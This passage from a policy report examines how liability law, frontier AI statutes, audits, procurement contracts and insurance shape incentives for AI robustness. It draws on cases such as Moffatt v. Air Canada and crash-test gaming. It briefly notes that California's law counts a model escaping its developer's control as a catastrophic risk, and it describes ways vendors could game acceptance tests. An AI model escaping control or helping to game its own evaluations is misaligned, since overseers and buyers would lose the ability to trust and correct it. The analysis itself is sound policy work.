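- The court will presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
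- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The second point strengthens Article 15, because a developer that breaches it may also find it harder to defend a claim. However, the Article 15 duty does not apply until December 2027, and the vague phrase "appropriate level" will make some breaches hard to prove.

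The directive also gives developers a reason to look for failures. They can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defense. Because the defense depends on what was known in the field, a developer can't protect itself by failing to test. It also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

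Many of the failures described earlier would still fall outside the directive. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. If an agent deleted a family's photographs in Europe, the family might have a claim for the cost of recovering them, but a company that lost its database the same way would have to rely on its contract or another law.

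### The airline chatbot case

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how another kind of liability can apply to an ordinary chatbot error. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even after traveling. In fact, Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained.

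Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt learned of the chatbot's error when Air Canada refused the refund, and a saved screenshot of the answer provided unusually good evidence. If the chatbot had wrongly told a traveler that no discount existed, the traveler would probably have paid the full fare and never known. If one in 50 misled customers obtained the same C$812, the airline would expect to pay about C$16 per wrong answer. That might justify a simple check on answers about refunds, but not an expensive effort to find rare errors.

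The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it shows only who paid in one case. The comparison of cash-machine fraud across countries is better evidence that liability can change how carefully companies behave.

### What the frontier AI laws cover

American states have concentrated on disclosure and audits for the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must publish information about their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

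California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

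These laws address disasters so large that the company could not pay for the damage, which is where liability is weakest. They aren't designed to improve everyday reliability, so a developer could comply and still sell a model that usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Audits could make developers' results more trustworthy if the auditors are independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories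 reduced their emissions. This suggests that a law on AI audits should specify who selects and pays the auditor.

Pollution is easier to measure than robustness, however, and even an honest auditor can miss rare failures, just as a buyer's short pilot can.

### Would developers prepare only for the required test?

A required test can also become the new target, as a car-safety test did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced its small-overlap crash test in 2012. In the test, the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The crash resembles hitting a tree or pole with the car's front corner.

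The test was voluntary, but by 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models in response. Nearly three quarters of those models then earned the top rating, "good". The institute next tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. Three would have been "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

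The institute added a passenger-side rating in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it evaluated were rated good. At least some carmakers could therefore protect both sides, so a technical limit alone doesn't explain why others had strengthened only one.

The original test was still useful. The institute found that drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, though some carmakers had improved only the part that the institute measured. A required AI test might likewise make systems better at the cases it covers but no better at others.

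The institute could have made this strategy riskier by choosing at random which side to test. A carmaker that strengthened only the driver's side would then have had a 50% chance of a bad result. An AI regulator could draw fresh cases at random from a large secret pool. But a car has only two sides, while customers can make countless kinds of request, so the regulator would have to keep adding cases from complaints and incidents.

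Organizations can also influence the targets they are judged against. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how American agencies responded to a 1993 law that made them set goals and report results. Some learned to choose goals they were sure to meet. For example, the Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days in 2023, took 218 days, and set its 2025 goal at 215.

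Other goals left out the most important errors. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for identifying suspicious travelers and cargo had exceeded every target. The targets covered the system's uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travelers denied boarding, but not its accuracy or how often it wrongly flagged people.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even if nobody games the test, a rule can backfire when two companies share the work of making a product safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that turns it into a product. The developer raises safety to s0, and the specialist then raises it to s1. In the simplest version, the product earns s1 in revenue, the developer spends s0², and the specialist spends (s1 − s0)².

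Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each earns half of every extra unit of safety, so each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40. The developer can stop its safety work because the specialist must still reach 0.40 to sell the product. The developer's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.06 that its safety work cost. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market, but the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

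| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any legal minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A higher minimum raises safety, but at 0.60 the specialist barely breaks even. Minimums for both companies can double safety and increase both companies' profits. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, but without the law, neither can trust the other to do more than its own interests require.

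Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, at least one weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They find the same effect in computer simulations where companies choose both safety and performance. But they assume that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it exactly. Tsoy's model, in which specialists compete, doesn't produce the effect.

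This result matters for the EU because Article 15 applies to the finished high-risk system, which may use another company's model. The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including risk assessment and cybersecurity for the most powerful ones, but those duties don't set a minimum for everyday robustness. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonized standards for such models. A weak standard under Article 15 could therefore leave specialists to do work that the original developer might have done more cheaply.

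### Rules that rely on what developers know

A regulator may be unable to inspect a model, but it can give developers a reason to act on what they know about it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes charging developers an entry fee and making their permitted earnings depend on test results. Suppose the rule requires a system to get more than 90% of cases right. The regulator charges $90,000, draws 100 random cases and lets the developer earn up to $1,000 for each one its system handles correctly. A developer whose system is right 95% of the time expects to earn $95,000 and enters the market, while one whose system is right 85% of the time expects to earn $85,000 and stays out.

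Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can keep out every developer that breaks a rule and admit every one that follows it only if, roughly, any random mixture of systems that fail the rule also fails it. A rule requiring a minimum average accuracy meets this condition, since switching at random between two systems that are each right 85% of the time still gives 85% accuracy.

A developer can sometimes satisfy a rule about the worst-served group without improving any system. Suppose a speech-recognition system must understand at least 75% of requests from native speakers and at least 75% from non-native speakers. One system understands 95% of requests from native speakers and 65% from non-native speakers, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, will understand 80% of requests from each group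 and pass. If the regulator tries to ban such mixtures based on their test results, it will also reject a single system that understands 80% of requests from each group, because the results are the same.

Some people might accept the mixture as fairer, because every speaker has the same chance. It would also be less consistent.

Checklists usually have the same problem if a system fails by missing any one item. A regulator could avoid it by using a weighted average that counts a dangerous mistake as, say, 100 ordinary ones, because two systems that each exceed the permitted harm would still exceed it when mixed. The regulator would have to choose the weights and include enough dangerous cases in the test.

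The scheme also assumes that developers know how well their systems perform and care only about expected earnings. A small company whose system met the rule might still stay out because it could not afford to fail a test by bad luck.

### Who would do the testing?

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have much of the legal authority they need to test AI. They propose that agencies match evaluation to risk by tracking the performance of every AI project, continuously checking the quality of more important ones, and running careful pilots or randomized trials for those with high stakes.

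A trial in Colorado shows why user satisfaction isn't enough. Staff who handled unemployment benefits liked an AI tool that helped them establish facts, but it did not make them faster than the comparison group.

The proposal also addresses contracts that forbid testing. A startup offered a law school an AI platform under a license that barred any "test or review" of it, but dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that lawmakers make such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

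Legal authority achieves little without money and staff. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluators. Ho and colleagues therefore want foundations to help pay for an independent evaluation institute, modeled on a nonprofit that has tested social programs since the 1970s. They also warn that the strongest federal rules on AI testing are executive guidance, which a new administration can withdraw.

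### What stricter rules could cost

Testing costs are hardest for small companies to bear. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission on the effects of its proposed AI rules, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A setup cost of €250,000 comes to €250 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and €25,000 per customer for a company with ten. The cost under the final act may differ, and many companies already have such a system. Still, a rule could drive out a small developer with a robust product and leave buyers with fewer choices.

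Delay can also harm people. In the Swedish screening trial, AI raised the share of breast cancers that radiologists found at screening by 6.7 percentage points. If the same difference held elsewhere, a one-year delay affecting screened women with 10,000 such cancers would mean about 670 more were missed at screening. But releasing Epic's first sepsis model earlier would only have put a weak product into hospitals sooner. Regulators need the test because they don't know in advance which case they face.

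Liability can also discourage useful products, though the evidence doesn't show that it always does. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability increased the ratio of research and development spending to sales by about 15%. The study predates modern AI, and a small software company may respond differently from a manufacturer.

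## What can buyers require through contracts and insurance?

A buyer can make a seller responsible for failures that no law covers, such as the loss of a company's database, if the seller agrees to this in the contract. The contract can require tests before payment and after updates, warnings about failures elsewhere, and compensation. If these terms are worded carelessly, the seller can evade most of them.

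### How long should an acceptance test be?

Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases. It needs a test that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time. If the test has n independent trials and allows up to c failures, a system with a true failure rate of p passes with probability

P(pass) = sum over i from 0 to c of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

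If the buyer allows no failures, a system at the 1% failure limit has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n trials. That chance drops below 5% at 299 trials, close to the 300 that the rule of three gives. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 trials. The last column assumes that each trial costs $20 to run and check.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Cost |
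|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% | $5,980 |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% | $9,460 |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% | $12,560 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 5% | 57% | 99.9% | $20,980 |

All four tests protect the buyer equally well against a system that fails 1% of the time, but the shorter tests reject more good systems. About a quarter of the time, the shortest test rejects a system whose true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of what the contract allows.

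Running 473 trials instead of 299 costs another $3,480 and lowers the chance of rejecting this good system from 26% to 8%. The extra trials are worthwhile if a wrong rejection would cost the buyer more than about $20,000, for instance because the buyer would have to start the purchase again. Allowing a second failure is worthwhile if a wrong rejection would cost more than about $55,000, and allowing five is worthwhile above about $335,000.

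Shorter tests are also harder for sellers to pass. To have a 95% chance of passing the shortest test, a developer needs a system that fails about once in 5,800 cases, compared with once in 400 for the longest. A buyer that saves money by choosing a shorter test may therefore receive higher bids, or no bids from developers whose systems are good enough.

The contract should also limit how often a seller can retake the test. With five attempts at the shortest test, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing at least once.

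### Keeping the test honest

If the buyer draws test cases from its own work and keeps them secret, the seller can't train on them before the test, and the mix of cases will resemble actual use. But a seller that runs the model on its own computers sees every case during the test and could train on them before the next one. So the buyer needs either new cases for each test or a contract that bars the seller from training on old ones. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the General Services Administration's first draft of its AI clause, treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which sellers could not use for training. It also let the government keep its methods secret.

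A seller could also give the test account a stronger model or more computing time than ordinary users get. The buyer can prevent this by testing the service its staff will use, without announcing when.

Repeated runs show whether a system succeeds on the same case every time. A seller could pass this test by storing each answer and returning it when the same request recurs, but rewording the requests makes that much harder.

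But repeated runs don't replace separate cases, so the contract has to state whether its limit applies to runs or to cases. If a system fails 0.1% of runs at random, and each case is run five times with any failure counting against the case, the system fails about 0.5% of cases. Its chance of passing the 299-case test drops from 74% to 22%.

### A separate limit for dangerous errors

An overall failure limit of 1% counts a late reply and a payment to a stranger equally. A buyer can add a stricter limit for severe errors, such as 0.1%, but showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes 2,995 trials without a severe error, or $59,900 at $20 per trial.

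A buyer who knows where severe errors can occur needs far fewer trials. Suppose they are possible only in refunds above $1,000, which make up 5% of requests. A limit of 0.1% of all requests is then the same as 2% of large refunds, so 149 trials on large refunds are enough. If severe errors also occur in other requests, this test will miss them.

Sellers may argue afterward about which errors were severe, so the contract should give examples. A system can avoid severe errors by refusing every large refund. A buyer that needs those refunds processed has to set a minimum completion rate as well.

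### What happens when the model changes

An acceptance test covers only the version tested, so the buyer can require the seller to keep that version available until the new one passes. A seller may still avoid the test by describing a new model as routine maintenance, so this requirement should cover any change that could affect the system's answers.

Frequent retesting makes a buyer more likely to reject an acceptable model. If a seller updates its model every month and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 12 versions pass the shortest test is only 3%. The chance rises to 36% if the test allows one failure, 73% if it allows two and 99% if it allows five. Twelve of the longest tests would cost about $252,000 a year. A buyer could save money by running the old and new versions on the same cases and having people check only the answers that differ, but it would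 miss mistakes that both versions make.

A lack of time can limit a buyer's testing as much as a lack of money. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the GSA's final clause, which requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to both the old and new versions for at least 30 days before replacing a model, or 15 days for a minor update. At five minutes per case, one person would need about 11 working days to check 1,049 cases, nearly the whole 15-day period.

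Zava advises private buyers to copy this term and prepare their tests in advance. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close the same day, so a customer that ran its tests there would have had to replace both the model and the testing service.

### Warnings about failures elsewhere

A failure that one buyer experiences once a decade will occur about 20 times a year among 200 customers of the same size. If contracts required the vendor to report serious failures to every customer, each buyer could learn from the others' failures.

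The GSA clause covers part of this by giving a contractor seven days to report a material change that degrades a model's performance or truthfulness or weakens its safeguards. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor can avoid reporting by not checking for changes. A buyer can reduce this problem by starting the period when any customer complains and by requiring regular tests. The March draft also required notice of security incidents within 72 hours, but a wrong answer is not usually a security incident.

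Records help the buyer find out what went wrong. For AI agents, the final clause requires a summary of the recorded steps, the sources retrieved and any human access. Zava notes that the summary covers only what the system already records, and suggests that buyers request one during the pilot to see what is missing.

### Making the seller pay for mistakes

A contract that makes the seller pay for each failure gives it a reason to prevent even failures that the acceptance test missed. In the earlier example, system B makes 66 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases than system A, and its robustness costs $5,000. Each mistake costs the buyer $50 and a patient or customer $200. If the seller has to pay only the buyer's $50 per mistake, supplying B saves it $3,300 in payments, which is less than the robustness costs, so it will supply A. If it has to pay the full $250, B saves it $16,500, so it will supply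 B.

The buyer has little reason to demand more than $50 unless it must also compensate the people harmed. Contracts therefore work better when the law makes the buyer liable to people outside the contract.

The payment also gives the seller less reason to prevent mistakes if some go unnoticed. If the buyer detects only one in five, a seller that owes $250 for each detected mistake pays an average of $50 per mistake. Fees for good results have a similar weakness. A seller that earns a fee for each customer request it resolves, and counts silence as success, gets paid when a customer gives up.

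An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, can protect the buyer against lawsuits. The seller can limit the indemnity's value by excluding losses from wrong answers, setting a low maximum payout or blaming the buyer's instructions. If the seller covers every loss, the buyer has less reason to check the system's work, so it may make sense for the two to share losses.

### What the public model contracts require

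Public buyers in Europe and the United States can start from official texts. None sets a maximum failure rate.

| Text | Status | What it requires on robustness | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses for high-risk AI, 2025 | Voluntary | An "appropriate level", with details for the parties to add | Supplier before delivery; buyer may audit |
| White House memorandum on buying AI, April 2025 | Guidance to agencies | No fixed level | Agency, preferably on data the vendor can't see |
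| White House memorandum on "unbiased" AI, December 2025 | Guidance to agencies | Mainly concerns truthfulness and neutrality | Vendor supplies documents |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contract term for purchases of language models | No fixed level | Government may run its own tests |

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) address robustness most directly. The Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Article 8 of the clauses uses nearly the same words as Article 15 of the AI Act. Annex G has a blank for the required accuracy, and Annex H has one for the measures that will make the system robust. Buyers could write the 473-trial test into these annexes, but those in a hurry might copy the general wording, which would give them no number to enforce.

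In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticizes the Commission for leaving Article 8 almost unchanged when it revised the clauses, apart from adding a reference to the AI Act.

Other articles are stronger. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and must do so in the buyer's environment if asked. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects found by an audit within a reasonable time is in default. The buyer normally pays for the audit and the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach.

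The clauses also leave it to the supplier to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable and to carry out the new assessment after a substantial modification. An update counts as substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A supplier could decide that a model update that worsens results on rare cases does neither. The supplier's indemnity covers claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, so it would not normally cover a wrong decision about somebody's benefits.

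Buyers can still benefit from using the clauses now, because they bind the supplier as soon as they are part of a signed contract, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. For AI that isn't high-risk, the Commission offers a lighter version that buyers can adapt, according to its *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general policy for federal AI purchases. Its April 2025 memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to use performance-based contracts, which specify the results a seller must achieve (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum*). Such contracts could set a limit on failures, but each agency has to choose the limit.

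OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) followed in December. Vendors must provide at least a use policy, documents describing the model or system, resources for users and a way to give feedback, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. Agencies may also ask for evaluation results. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procurement policies. In May, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers instructions in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026). Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

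The GSA clause gives agencies more practical power. The government may run its own automated tests on the system its employees use, and may suspend that system at any time. Contractors must also use reasonable efforts to make a model acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, which could discourage guessing. But the clause covers only products in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 analysis by the law firm Wiley. It would not cover a conventional program that finds damaged buildings in aerial images.

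The clause took effect in October as a temporary departure from the usual regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come. Will reports that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It is too early to tell whether the clause makes systems more reliable.

### Who has the power to demand better terms?

Most companies buy AI on the provider's standard terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud did not promise correct answers in their 2025 business terms. They capped most liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and their indemnities mainly concerned intellectual property. Large customers can negotiate different terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

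Capping a provider's liability at one year's fees removes most of its incentive to prevent rare, expensive failures. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for a model and has a 1% chance each year of losing $500,000 through the provider's fault. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, but the provider bears at most $200 of it. Without the cap, the provider would have to reduce the risk or charge at least another $4,800 a year, and a customer with little to lose may prefer the lower price that comes with the cap.

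The US government has far more bargaining power than most customers. In October 2026 it obtained a 40% discount on the use of Anthropic's models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Even so, the General Services Administration (GSA) softened its AI clause after industry objected. The March version required contractors to provide tools for the government's automated tests, but the final version only requires them to make their best efforts to do so.

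The March draft also made a contractor pay all reasonable costs of removing a system if the government ended the contract because the system broke the rules on truthfulness and neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft capped these costs and gave the contractor a chance to fix the problem first. The final cap is 25% of the affected order, so a contractor with a $400,000 order would owe at most $100,000 toward removal, however much the agency spent. But the final clause drops the earlier drafts' limit on suspensions, which allowed the GSA to suspend a system only until the seller had fixed the problem.

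Some sellers can't promise much because they depend on someone else's model. BSA, a software trade association, objected that contractors can't "flow up" the government's requirements to model developers. The final clause partly accommodates this objection. If a company other than the contractor decides to retire a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the replacement. A buyer dealing with such a contractor should ask what the contractor's agreement with the developer guarantees.

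### Why insurers are wary of AI

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to learn how likely they are. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and American insurers fund the crash tests that led carmakers to strengthen their cars. AI insurance could work the same way if robust systems cost less to insure.

Suppose two systems could each cause a $5 million loss, with a chance of 1 in 500 a year for the first and 1 in 2,000 for the second. Their expected annual losses are $10,000 and $2,500. If an insurer can tell them apart, robustness saves the second developer about $7,500 a year in premiums. If it can't, it must charge both about $6,250 plus its costs. The second developer may then decide not to buy insurance, which leaves the insurer with the worse risks, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

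Past claims give an insurer only limited help in telling the two systems apart. For every 1,000 customers, it would expect two claims a year with the first system and one every two years with the second. By the time the insurer had enough claims to be sure of the difference, the developers would probably have replaced both models.

Failures can also affect many customers at once. If 1,000 buyers of the first system have independent accidents, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year. If the losses instead come from a bad update to one model that all 1,000 depend on, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1-in-500 chance each year of owing $5 billion. The average annual cost is the same, but few insurers could survive a $5 billion loss.

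Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. These examples don't show how many policies exclude AI, so a buyer has to read its own policy and the seller's.

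### What does AI performance insurance cover?

Other insurers sell protection against poor performance, as Munich Re has done since 2018 with aiSure. A developer promises that its system will reach a certain performance level, and the insurance covers the agreed cost if it doesn't. This can make a small developer's guarantee credible, because the buyer no longer depends on the developer having enough money to pay.

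In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance for claims by people harmed when an AI tool underperforms, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported in May of that year that a single mistake would not be enough for a payout. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

Insurance that pays only after a clear fall in average performance is less useful against rare failures. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a year at 95% accuracy and starts sending ten large payments a year to strangers. Its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, so the policy would not cover the losses. A buyer worried about such payments should look for a policy that covers a single severe error.

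Munich Re and Armilla both say they assess a system before they insure it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure AI agents, combines insurance with a published standard and regular tests. Insurers could use these checks to reward robustness by refusing fragile systems and charging more to cover them. But none of the three appears to have published the prices or claims data that would show whether more robust systems cost less to insure. A developer could get some evidence by asking several insurers for quotes on the same system, first with its average score alone and then with results from repeated runs and tests on rare cases.
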